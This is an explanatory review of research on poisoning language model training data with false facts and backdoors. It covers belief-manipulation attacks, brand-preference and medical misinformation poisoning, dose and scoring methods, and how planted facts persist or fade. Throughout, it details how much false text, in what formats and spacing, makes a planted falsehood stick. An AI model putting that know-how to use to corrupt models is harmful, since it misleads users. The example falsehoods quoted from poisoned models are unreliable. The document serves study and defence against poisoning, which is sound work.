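# False Facts Planted in the Training Data of Language Models

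## What a planted false fact is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. Whatever it can state about the world comes from the text its developers trained it on, so false statements in that text can change what it states. A planted false fact is a wrong link between two real things that a model has learned from altered training data. For example, a model trained on many copies of the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" might complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" where it used to put "Paris". Researchers plant such facts on purpose, usually in fairly small models, to learn how much false text it takes, how far the error spreads and whether later training removes it. They worry about false facts in training data because developers gather much of it from the public web, where anyone can write.

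### How text becomes an answer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as a map from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program feeds text to the model and slightly adjusts its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No step checks whether the text is true, so training on "The capital of France is Berlin" raises the probability of "Berlin" after "The capital of France is" in the same way that a true sentence would raise the probability of "Paris". Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of "Berlin" lowers the combined probability of the other tokens.

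Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model starts from random weights and is trained on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put the usual amount at trillions of tokens and used 100 billion in their own experiments. The pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts with good responses. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses and shifting probability towards the better response in each pair.

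Continual pretraining means training an existing model further to predict the next word in new text. Developers use it to keep models up to date. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studies it because the new text inevitably mixes verified facts with speculation and error.

The effect of the false text depends on when in training it is added. During pretraining, the model sees Berlin and Paris together, before it has learned either answer. In continual pretraining, the model has already learned Paris from its original corpus, and the false text has to override that answer.

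### Subject, relation, object

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A false association keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, as in (France, capital, Berlin). *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) has an example of the same form, in which the Eiffel Tower's location changes from Paris to Rome. The wrong object is called the "counterfactual object" in that paper, an "incorrect" object with the symbol o_false in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), and the "injected" answer elsewhere. All of these terms correspond to the planted answer, which is the false answer in the altered training data.

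A new triple can add to what a model encodes without contradicting it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes modifying a fact that a model already encodes from injecting a fact that it lacks, such as a birth date where it had none. When a relation allows several objects, as sibling and occupation do, an injected object is added to the existing ones. Replacing Paris with Berlin is a modification. A country normally has only one capital, so the false answer can be compared with a definite true one, and the scores described below depend on having that true answer.

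### Backdoors, accidents, edits and web pages

Much of the research on poisoned training data concerns backdoors. A backdoor has a trigger, a string in the prompt that switches on a trained behaviour, and without the trigger the model behaves normally. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models that produce gibberish after a certain string and coherent text otherwise. The false facts covered here need no trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried three backdoors and one attack without a trigger, which they call belief manipulation. One of the resulting models gave an answer to a plain question about Texas and California in which Texas was the smaller state. Because anybody who asks can get the wrong answer, a planted fact can affect more users than a backdoor, but it is also easier to find for a tester who thinks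 of the right question.

Models also make factual mistakes that nobody planted. Churina and colleagues attribute hallucination to unstable or low-confidence output, whereas they find that repeated false text promotes one particular rival to the true answer. The difference should show across several wrong answers, but not in a single one. A model that is unsure of the capital of France might answer Lyon, Marseille or Berlin, while a model with the planted fact would repeatedly answer Berlin.

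Editing a model's weights directly can produce the same wrong answer without a false corpus. Rank-One Model Editing, a method from Meng and colleagues, treats a weight matrix in one middle layer as a store of keys and values. It computes a key from the model's internal activity on the subject's name (their example is Seattle's Space Needle) and searches for a value that makes the model output the new object, Paris. It then adds a correction to the matrix so that the key yields that value, while changing the rest of the store as little as possible. Training on false text changes the weights much less directly, through many small updates whose side effects depend on the rest of the corpus, so findings about edits don't automatically apply to it.

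Many assistants also fetch web pages while they answer. If a page says that Berlin is the capital of France, the assistant may repeat the error, but its weights have not changed and the error comes only from the page. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) make this distinction in *Misinformation Without Triggers* when they classify a 2020 Alexa incident as a failure of source selection rather than of training.

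### How much false text

One measure of the dose is the number of false statements about one fact. At Tian and Rizoiu's dose of 1,000, the training text contains 1,000 sentences that give a target country the wrong capital.

The false sentences can replace true ones or be added alongside them, and Tian and Rizoiu tried both. In one study, they replaced every true sentence about a target country's capital with a false one, so the new corpus contains no contradictions about the capital. In the other, they kept 465 true sentences per country and added the false ones. The second design is presumably closer to training on the open web, where true pages stay up when someone posts a false one. Even full replacement only changes the new corpus, and an existing model has usually already learned the true capital.

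Other studies report percentages of different things. Zhang and colleagues measure the poison rate as a share of all pretraining tokens, so their usual 0.1% means a billion poisoned tokens in every trillion. Churina and colleagues use corpora that contain only true and false statements of the chosen facts, so a ratio of 0.5 means that half of those statements are false. In a general pretraining corpus, false statements at that ratio could still be a very small share of the text.

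Several of these figures can describe the same training run. With 1,000 false sentences and 465 true ones about a country's capital, about 68% of the sentences on that subject are false. The false sentences for all eleven target countries together make up about 35% of the training tokens, because the corpus also covers other countries. They would be a tiny share of everything the model has ever trained on, including its original pretraining. Statements also vary in length. Each of these sentences is 8 to 20 tokens long, and the model goes through the whole set three times. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens, so a thousand of the short sentences, counted once, contain about as much text as five to twelve of those documents.

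The conversion also fails when corpora differ in size. Souly and colleagues put the same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, into corpora of different sizes. The documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion weights and 0.0035%, more than twenty times as much, for one with 600 million. The backdoor worked in both models. In these experiments, success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. The same may not hold for planted facts, because a false fact about Paris has to compete with the many sentences about Paris in ordinary text, while a backdoor's made-up trigger does not appear there.

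### Scoring the answer

Researchers use a direct probe to test whether the false text has taken effect. The probe is a plain question or an unfinished sentence about the altered fact. Researchers can compare the probabilities the model gives to the true and false answers, or let the model write an answer and then label it themselves.

Churina and colleagues use the log-likelihood difference:

log p(true) − log p(false)

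The measure is the log probability of the true answer minus that of the false answer, both given the same prompt. The log probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A positive difference means that the model assigns the true answer a higher probability. This difference is called the model's "belief", in the limited sense of a learned preference between two alternatives.

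Tian and Rizoiu, whose main experiment is a capital-guessing game, put the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Lt be the mean log probability per token of the true answer and Lf that of the false one. The planted-answer preference is then

exp(Lf) / (exp(Lt) + exp(Lf))

and a value above 0.5 means that the planted answer scores higher. For one-token answers this is the log-likelihood difference in another form: if the difference is D, the preference is 1 / (1 + exp(D)).

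The two measures can disagree when answers have more than one token, because one sums the tokens' log probabilities and the other averages them. For example, if the true answer is a single token with a log probability of −2 and the false answer has three tokens at −1 each, the true answer has the higher sum (−2 against −3). But the false answer has the higher mean (−1 against −2), with a preference of 0.73. Churina and colleagues write that summing makes answers of different lengths comparable. That seems wrong, since an extra token can never raise the sum, but it probably has little effect on their results because few of their answers have more than one token.

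Here is the French example with invented numbers, on the assumption that each city is one token.

| | Before false training | After false training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability of Paris | −0.1 | −4 |
| Log probability of Berlin | −5 | −3 |
| Probability of Paris | 90% | 1.8% |
| Probability of Berlin | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| Log-likelihood difference | 4.9 | −1 |
| Planted-answer preference | 0.007 | 0.73 |

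On both scores, Berlin is now ahead of Paris, but a model that draws its next word according to these probabilities would write Berlin only about 5% of the time. Words other than Berlin and Paris, such as "a", "the", "located" or a third city, account for 93% of the probability. The scores compare only the two candidates and ignore the rest, so 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance of a false answer.

Tian and Rizoiu give the same warning, and one of their runs shows why. They trained two small models on 999 false sentences spread over the target countries. The probability that an answer would begin with the false capital was about 13% in both models, compared with under 1% after truthful training, but neither model wrote a false capital on any of 55 prompts.

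Many studies report only which answer scores higher. The efficacy score in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* is the percentage of altered facts for which the false object is likelier than the true one. Zhang and colleagues compare whole responses, and count an attack as successful if a sentence that favours the planted answer is likelier than its mirror image. Reporting only which answer is ahead can hide a large shift in the gap between them. In the smallest model that Tian and Rizoiu trained, at a dose of 500, some facts still passed the probe, but the true capital's average lead on those facts had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token.

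Labelling the generated text avoids these problems but creates others. Churina and colleagues sort outputs into correct, poisoned and ambiguous, where ambiguous covers any output that matches neither the correct nor the poisoned answer. Tian and Rizoiu use six labels: the truth, the planted falsehood, conflicting assertions, abstention, another answer, and an invalid response. Searching for the word "Berlin" is not enough to assign a label, because one response can name both the true city and the false one. Two annotators who did not know which training had produced each answer agreed on 656 of 660.

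The counting rule can affect the result far more than the annotators do. Tian and Rizoiu asked a version of Meta's Llama model that had been trained on false facts for the capitals of 12 countries. It gave one planted answer if only a bare city name counted, and six if a full sentence counted too. When the prompt asked for a sentence, it gave eleven. Of 17 false assertions from this model, ten came on prompts where the true capital scored higher than the false one, so a test that only compared the candidates' scores would have missed those ten.

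### Why the comparison model must also train

If the model trained on the Berlin sentences gets worse at answering questions in general, the false fact may not be the cause. Further training on a narrow set of short sentences can make a model forget other things, whether the sentences are true or false. A comparison with the untouched model can't separate this effect from the effect of the false fact.

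A matched truthful control separates them. A second copy of the starting model goes through the same number of sentences, in the same order, with the same wording, schedule and random seed, except that the target sentences name Paris. (The match is not quite exact, because city names can differ in their number of tokens.)

The choice of control can change the conclusion. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a model on text that makes Beijing the capital of Spain, and another copy on text that names Madrid. On MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on the false capital scored 4.39 percentage points below the starting model but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on the true one, a gap small enough to be chance. A comparison with the starting model alone would have suggested that the false fact did serious damage.

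Their Llama experiment had worse problems. After training on true capitals, the model answered all 12 factual questions correctly, but it gave the same irrelevant passage in response to all 768 prompts that asked it to choose between A and B. The matching model trained on false capitals gave invalid responses to 648 of those prompts. Without the first model for comparison, this result would have suggested that false facts ruin a model's ability to make decisions.

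One control run may not be enough. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the Spanish experiment with new random seeds, one model trained on true facts fell from 77% to 61% on MMLU, and its counterpart trained on false facts scored 10.4 points higher. That gap is unlikely to mean that false geography improves a model. For some of the capital-guessing runs, they trained a second truthful model with a different seed to measure how much two truthful models disagree.

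The truthful twin was also trained on extra statements of the right answer. The gap between the twins therefore shows the effect of replacing true sentences with false ones, which may be larger than the effect of adding false sentences alone. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of adding them, because their comparison models were trained without the poisoned documents.

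## Models trained from scratch on corpora with planted falsehoods

Training a new model on a corpus that already contains false text is the closest laboratory equivalent of planting a false fact on the web. Such training is expensive, so few groups have done it with false or slanted claims, and their models are far smaller than commercial ones. In each group's experiments, a small share of false text changed which answer a pretrained model was more likely to give, but the results differ on how much of that change remained after the model was trained to be an assistant.

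### False comparisons in 0.1% of the corpus

Zhang and colleagues ran the first such test in 2024. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. For the belief experiment, 0.1% of the tokens came from invented chats in which a user asks an assistant to compare two things and the assistant gives an answer the researchers had chosen. Fifty of the comparisons were factual, and the assistant always answered them wrongly, saying for example that Europe is larger than Africa or that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. In the other fifty, the assistant favoured a product over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and the researchers picked the favoured brand at random.

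For each comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. The researchers put 40 in the training text and kept 10 for testing, so the trained model had been trained on the comparisons but not on the test questions. The chats imitated the formats of five existing assistants. The researchers assumed that an attacker would not know the format they later used in post-training, so none of the five matched it.

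Zhang and colleagues then turned each model into an assistant, with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on the same two public collections of answers. After both stages, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models with the same post-training did, for both facts and products. The paper shows the increases as bars without printed values, on an axis that ends at 25 percentage points, so the largest increase was presumably no more than that. Model size made no clear difference.

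Success here required only that the model assign a higher likelihood to the false answer, not that it write that answer. The paper prints a few written answers but doesn't report how often the assistants wrote false ones. In the answer about Texas and California, the 7-billion-weight assistant supported the false comparison with a wrong area for each state (121,500 and 126,500 square miles).

These models may have learned the true answers, such as that Africa is larger than Europe, unusually weakly and so had little to unlearn. They trained on only about 5% of Dolma and averaged 47% to 51% on eight standard tests, while two fully trained models of the same family scored 56% and 63%.

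The amount of poisoned text was also large, at 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the corpus. If each model was trained on all 100 comparisons, as the number of models in the paper implies, it saw about a million poisoned tokens per comparison. Each comparison had only 40 training questions, so every short chat must have recurred several hundred times. The researchers' gibberish backdoor still worked when they lowered the rate to 0.001%. They tested the false facts only at 0.1%, so their experiment doesn't show how little false text would be enough.

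### Brand preferences at lower rates

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did vary the poison rate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They set it at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all pretraining tokens and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Much of the paper estimates how often text posted in web comments would end up in a training corpus, and the training experiment tests how that text would affect a model.

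They took three brand pairs from the earlier study (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and trained separate models for each pair. For every pair they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the chosen brand, used 40 in training and tested on the other 20. The score is how often the model gives the favourable answer a higher likelihood than the same answer with the brand names swapped. Models trained without the poison scored between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% expected if neither brand were favoured.

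The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that score, averaged over the three brand pairs. The last column is the shift after supervised fine-tuning divided by the shift before it.

| Weights | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned model, 0.1% | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
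| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest rate, base models of every size shifted by about 19 to 21 points. Raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% added little in the larger models, which suggests that the effect was already near its maximum. Fine-tuning then removed more than half of the shift in the smallest model and over 85% of it in the two largest.

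The remaining effect in the larger models may be due to chance, since a shift of one to three points is hard to distinguish from noise with only three brand pairs and 20 test questions for each. After fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-weight models were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points above the clean one at the three poisoning rates, so a hundred times as much poison made no visible difference.

The layout of the poisoned text mattered little before fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues compared text labelled "User" and "Assistant", text labelled "Q" and "A", and unlabelled text. All three shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% rate. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled text had the largest effect in the smallest model (9.0 points) and none in the largest (−0.3).

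### Why the two experiments disagree about persistence

Part of the disagreement comes from what each paper counts as persistence. Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if the model differs measurably from an unpoisoned model given the same post-training. By that rule, a remaining shift of 2.6 points might also qualify. Zhang and colleagues give only examples of the belief models' answers before post-training, so an increase of 10 points in the finished assistant could be most of the original effect or a small part of it.

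The amount of planted text does not seem to be the explanation. At 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on roughly 52 million tokens about one brand pair, around fifty times the average per comparison in the earlier study, and still lost most of the effect.

The fine-tuning data are a more likely cause. The earlier study used OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, while Graf and colleagues made two passes through the chat and safety parts of Dolci, a newer collection. Fine-tuning that changes the weights more would presumably erase more of the planted preference, but neither group varied the amount of fine-tuning, so this is a guess.

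The number of formats in the poisoned data might also matter. The earlier chats came in five formats, but each of the later models was trained on only one. A preference learned in several formats may depend less on any one of them, and so carry over better to the format the finished assistant uses.

In the table, larger models appear to lose more of their planted preferences during fine-tuning. If that trend continued, a 7-billion-weight model should keep none, yet Zhang and colleagues found an effect at that size and no clear trend up to it. But the two studies scaled training differently. Zhang and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens, or about 14 per weight for the largest, while the later study, shown in the table, gave each model about 40 tokens per weight. Model size and thoroughness of training could therefore each be responsible.

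The later result is weaker evidence about false facts than it looks, because the question of whether Citroën is better than Renault has no known answer. The clean models were near 50%, and fine-tuning moved the poisoned ones back towards that level. A model trained on a false capital might return to the true one more readily, since its corpus also contained the true answer. It might also keep the error if nothing in the fine-tuning data concerned capitals. Zhang and colleagues did include facts, and the bias on them survived post-training, but without a figure for the models before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the bias lasted better for facts or for brands.

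### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained models on false medical articles and judged the text the models wrote. The corpus was The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Most of its mentions of medical concepts are in papers and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, but many are in web pages.

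The false articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the supplement by Alber and colleagues, an OpenAI model wrote 5,000 articles for each chosen term, averaging 600 tokens each. Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news account of the study, gives the total as 150,000 articles. The researchers trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens per model. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens and ran a separate experiment on vaccines.

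If the six models correspond to three fields at two rates, each was trained on 157 or 314 million false tokens from a stock of about 30 million, so every article would have been repeated five to ten times. That is far less repetition than in the belief experiment, and the false claims came in long, varied articles instead of short chats.

The researchers tested the models by having them continue openings such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment". Medical experts then reviewed the passages, 5,400 of them according to Kowatek, for harmful content. The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages than the clean one. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes a significantly greater risk of medical harm with as little as 0.001% of the training data corrupted. That is about a million tokens in a run of 104.7 billion.

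This test is closer to ordinary use than a comparison of likelihoods, because people judged the text the models wrote. But it measures more than whether a model repeats a planted claim, since each false article makes several claims about its term and a passage can be harmful without repeating any of them. Small models also make dangerous medical mistakes without poisoning, so the result depends on the difference from the clean model. The experiment shows that false articles make models write worse medical text, but not how often a particular false claim replaced a particular true one.

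The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on standard tests, which included questions from medical board and entrance exams. The clinical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites this as a reason not to use benchmark scores as the main sign of safety. That seems right. There are two simple explanations for the similar scores. The exams cover all of medicine, so few questions would concern the poisoned terms. Also, a model with 1.3 billion weights probably answers many board questions by chance, in which case poisoning could lower its accuracy only slightly.

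Carew, who reviewed the study for physicians, considers the use of a single training corpus a significant limitation. The amount of true text about a term could well change the result, and The Pile mentions some of the terms much more often than others. (The paper also proposes a way to screen a model's output against a database of medical relations, which is a repair and not part of the training experiment.)

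### A fixed number of documents

All of these experiments set the poison as a percentage of the corpus. Souly and colleagues instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents in 72 training runs, three for each of 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents. Their gibberish backdoor worked at every model and corpus size they tested with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

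The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the average probability per token, so improbable text has a high perplexity. An increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text, and the successful runs ended with increases above 200. For the two smaller models, the researchers also halved and doubled the amount of clean text, with similar results. The backdoor emerged after about the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes.

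The pattern held for a second behaviour. Souly and colleagues resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its pretraining, adding examples in which a trigger switches the text from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many of these examples the model had been trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect.

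The brand experiment is a rough test of whether the same rule holds for a planted preference without a trigger. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the 65-million-weight model at a poisoning rate of 0.01% was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% on about 284,000. The base models shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the rates differed by a factor of ten. A second pair fits less well, since the 150-million-weight model at 0.01% (about 600,000 poisoned tokens) shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-weight model at 0.001% (about 520,000) by only 11.2. Overall, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in the base models much better than the percentage does.

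Neither a made-up trigger nor a choice between car brands has to compete with a settled answer in ordinary text, as a false capital of France does. A simple calculation shows how much that matters. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose that a corpus completes "The capital of France is" with Berlin F times and with Paris T times, and never with anything else. The best probability for Berlin is then

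F / (F + T)

For a made-up trigger, T is zero, so the fraction is 1 regardless of corpus size, and the model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. But with 250 false sentences and 1,000 true ones, the fraction is 20%. A corpus twenty times as large, gathered from the same kinds of sources, would have about 20,000 true sentences. With the same 250 false sentences, the fraction for Berlin would fall to 1.2%, and it would take 5,000 false sentences to bring it back to 20%.

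Real models don't match frequencies this exactly, and they also learn from related text, such as an article about the French parliament in Paris. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of false documents needed to overturn a well-known fact grows with the corpus. For an obscure fact with little true text about it, a fixed number might be enough. Souly and colleagues did not settle how the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

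### How a model gains and loses a fact during pretraining

How much a model learns from planted false sentences depends on more than their number, because the model partly forgets each sentence while it trains on other text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this learning and forgetting at every training step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took saved intermediate versions of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and continued the original pretraining with a few passages added.

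The passages described things that don't exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars called the Zorgon-Calidus government, so the models could not have learned about them before. Some models were trained on a passage once. Others were trained on it ten times, either in identical words or reworded each time, at intervals of 100 steps (updates of the weights, each based on a batch of many texts). The researchers tracked the log probability of the right ending for three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, a reworded version of it, and one that combined several statements.

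Each time a passage appeared in a batch, the log probability of the correct endings rose within a few steps, then fell as training continued on other text. The next appearance raised it again, to a higher peak if some of the previous gain remained. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact through many such small gains, each followed by some forgetting.

A simplified calculation shows how repetition and spacing work together. Let every appearance of "The capital of France is Berlin" add g to the log probability of Berlin, and let the model keep a fraction r of its total gain until the next appearance. After many repetitions, the peak gain settles at

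g / (1 − r)

If each appearance of the sentence adds a gain of g = 0.2 and none of it is kept until the next appearance, the total gain never exceeds 0.2, however often the sentence recurs. If half is kept, the total levels off at 0.4. If 90% is kept, it levels off at 2, which is enough to raise the probability of "Berlin" from 0.7% to 5%. The true process is less regular, since the first appearance of a passage had a larger effect than later ones.

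Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The remaining share of the gain fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the fact's last appearance doubled, so a model lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 500 and 1,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the equation they fit is logarithmic.) Extending the fitted line to zero gives the number of steps after which the whole gain is gone. If a fact's appearances are further apart than that, nothing accumulates. They call this gap the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rarely mentioned facts even in very long training. The threshold is an extrapolation, since they never varied the 100-step interval between appearances.

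This makes the fixed-number result more surprising. The 250 poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens apart in the 13-billion-weight model's training data and about 48 million apart in the 600-million-weight model's. Larger models may make up for the longer gaps by learning more from each document. Chang and colleagues did find larger gains per appearance in their 7-billion-weight model than in their smaller one. The gains did not grow during pretraining, which suggests that a model learns about as much from a new passage late in training as it does early on.

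Packing false sentences close together shortens the gaps between them, but it can make some of them less useful, because all the sentences in one batch contribute to a single update. When Souly and colleagues put many language-switching examples into the same batch, the model needed more examples in total. They suspect that it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on such examples. The model may also forget false text that is followed by a long stretch of clean text. In the same experiment, training for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. They compared only three mixtures, so they could not say which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

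Rewording a passage mostly helps the model recall the fact when it is phrased differently. Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger immediate gains than ten reworded versions, but the models usually forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the remaining improvement was similar. After training on reworded passages, the model did almost as well on new phrasings as on sentences it had been trained on. A user is unlikely to ask about a capital in the exact words of the false text, so varied wording should make a planted fact more likely to appear in answers. Rewording slowed forgetting only modestly, and not in every case. In the version with the most pretraining, gains on reworded test sentences faded equally fast after either kind of training, and gains on sentences that combined several statements faded faster after reworded training.

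Nothing in ordinary text contradicts claims about the Zorgon-Calidus government, so these measurements describe the easiest case for a new fact. A model trained on sentences that name Berlin as the capital of France would also see sentences in between that name Paris, and each of those would directly lower the probability of Berlin. The gain from each false sentence should therefore fade faster, and the false sentences would have to appear closer together for their gains to accumulate. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to change when the corpus contains related or conflicting facts. Because the capital of France is such a common fact, ordinary text already names Paris often and in many different wordings.

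## Existing models trained further on false statements

Training an existing model further takes far less compute than pretraining a new one, so researchers can vary the amount of false text and the kind of fact. In the studies below, training on enough false text about a fact changed many of the models' answers to direct questions about it. Results differ on which facts are easiest to change and whether larger models are harder to change.

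### Fifty-two facts, each with a false rival

Churina and colleagues took a published list of general knowledge questions and added some on mathematics, chemistry and translation. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed a plausible wrong answer to each question, and a researcher checked it. In these answers, the capital of France was Marseille, the supposedly unsinkable ship of 1912 was the Lusitania, and 5 × 6 was 25. The team then produced short texts about each fact in five styles (social media, wiki, news, forum and academic) and removed near-duplicates. They prepared 212 facts but could afford to train on only 52.

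The experiments used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In separate training runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false and the rest were true. A full run took about 11,600 steps of up to 1,024 tokens each, for a maximum of about 12 million tokens, or 230,000 per fact. Even at the 10% ratio, a model therefore trained on up to 23,000 tokens of false statements about each fact.

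### How the answers change with the dose

The table shows how often the trained models gave the planted answer, according to the paper's February 2026 revision and its first version from October 2025.

| False share of the statements | Planted answers, revised version | Planted answers, first version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% | 21–28% |
| 50% | 27–33% | over 60% in most models |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% | 79–91% |

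The highest figure in the revised version is about 64%, for the 7-billion-weight model. The exact percentages deserve little trust because the two versions differ so much, though both show the same steep rise. A stricter rule for what counts as a planted answer might explain the difference, since the counting rule also greatly affected the results for Tian and Rizoiu's Llama model.

The abstract of the revised version misleadingly gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text. At 50%, the models gave the planted answer only about 30% of the time. In an abstract for NeurIPS 2025, Churina and colleagues also wrote that minimal exposure is enough to change an answer. That may be true for a few facts, but at the lowest share of false text they tested, fewer than 10% of answers were the planted one.

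The curve looks less surprising when compared with the share of false text in the corpus. At the 10% ratio, the 3-billion-weight model gave 8% planted, 64% correct and 28% ambiguous answers. Excluding ambiguous answers, 11% were planted, almost exactly the false share of its training statements. Across the models, between 25% and 35% of answers were ambiguous, so the planted share of the remaining answers was between 36% and 51% at the 50% ratio, and at least 73% at the higher ratios. These shares are close to the fraction F / (F + T) from the simple frequency calculation for pretraining, though the original training may have left a small advantage for the true answer.

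The match is only rough. A model that always wrote its most likely answer would answer correctly on any fact for which a clear majority of the text was true. But the match suggests that the overall share of planted answers rises with the proportion of false text, with no threshold at which it suddenly jumps.

Churina and colleagues also conclude that most of the new false answers replaced correct ones, because planted answers rose by around 50 percentage points with the dose while the share of ambiguous answers hardly changed. If the training had merely confused the models, ambiguous answers should have become more common. In the first version of the paper, they even became rarer in the 3-billion-weight model, falling from 35% at the lowest dose to 15% at the highest.

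### How suddenly an answer changes

For individual facts, the shift from the true answer to the false one looked abrupt. Churina and colleagues saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and compared the log-likelihoods of the true and false answers at each one. For many facts, the true answer was more likely at one checkpoint and the false answer was more likely at the next.

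Part of this abruptness comes from the measurement. Apart from some extra checkpoints early on, they saved a copy of the model only after every tenth of the run, about every 1,160 steps, and they acknowledge they could not catch the exact moment of a change. Recording only which answer the model prefers also makes a smooth decline in the log-likelihood difference, say from 2 to −2, look like a sudden flip.

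On average over all 52 facts, in the 3-billion-weight model trained only on false statements, the first token of the true answer led that of the false one by 0.5 natural-log units at step 100. It trailed by 4.8 at step 1,161 and by 7.3 at the end of the run, after about ten times as many steps. About two thirds of this shift therefore happened in the first tenth of training. With equal amounts of true and false text, the shift was much slower, and the true answer trailed by only 0.6 halfway through and by 1.5 at the end.

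Even step 100 was probably too late to serve as the starting point. In the run with 10% false text, the true answer kept an average lead of 3 to 4 units throughout, so a lead of 0.5 suggests that the wholly false text had already done much of its work. A hundred steps cover about 100,000 tokens, or 2,000 per fact. (The paper equates that number of tokens with a thousand steps, but its own settings make a thousand steps about a million tokens.)

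How quickly a model changes also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Churina and colleagues found that the smallest model changed quickly at a high learning rate, but changed less in one pass through the corpus when they made the rate a hundred times smaller. The number of false texts needed may therefore depend on the training schedule.

### What the models write

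Churina and colleagues fed the models' false answers back in and asked for an explanation, because a short false answer doesn't show whether the model can also write a consistent text around it.

Early in training, the explanations were fluent. After 300 steps on false text, the 7-billion-weight model wrote that the atomic number of helium is 4 because its nucleus has 4 protons (it has 2). After 100 steps, it wrote that adding 5 to itself 6 times gives 25. The 3-billion-weight model described the Lusitania as a White Star liner that sank on its maiden voyage in 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. Nearly all of these details belong to the Titanic, so the model seems to have kept the original story and changed the ship's name. Its explanation of why Marseille is the capital of France only described the city's port, food and festivals.

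Later checkpoints often produced repetitive or irrelevant text that still contained the false answer. After 11,800 steps with 90% false text, the 3-billion-weight model still named Marseille as the capital but continued in the style of a travel forum, with requests for restaurant tips and advice on neighbourhoods. When asked to explain its arithmetic, the 7-billion-weight model wrote "5 × 6 = 25" over and over.

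Churina and colleagues describe these as two stages, with the model losing the ability to explain the false fact while keeping the fact itself. Their examples don't fit this order very neatly, since the repeated arithmetic comes from step 300, when the helium explanation was still fluent in another run of the same size. The first stage is also hard to interpret, because a model without this training might explain a wrong answer just as readily if asked. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that training on false statements has changed anything beyond the answer.

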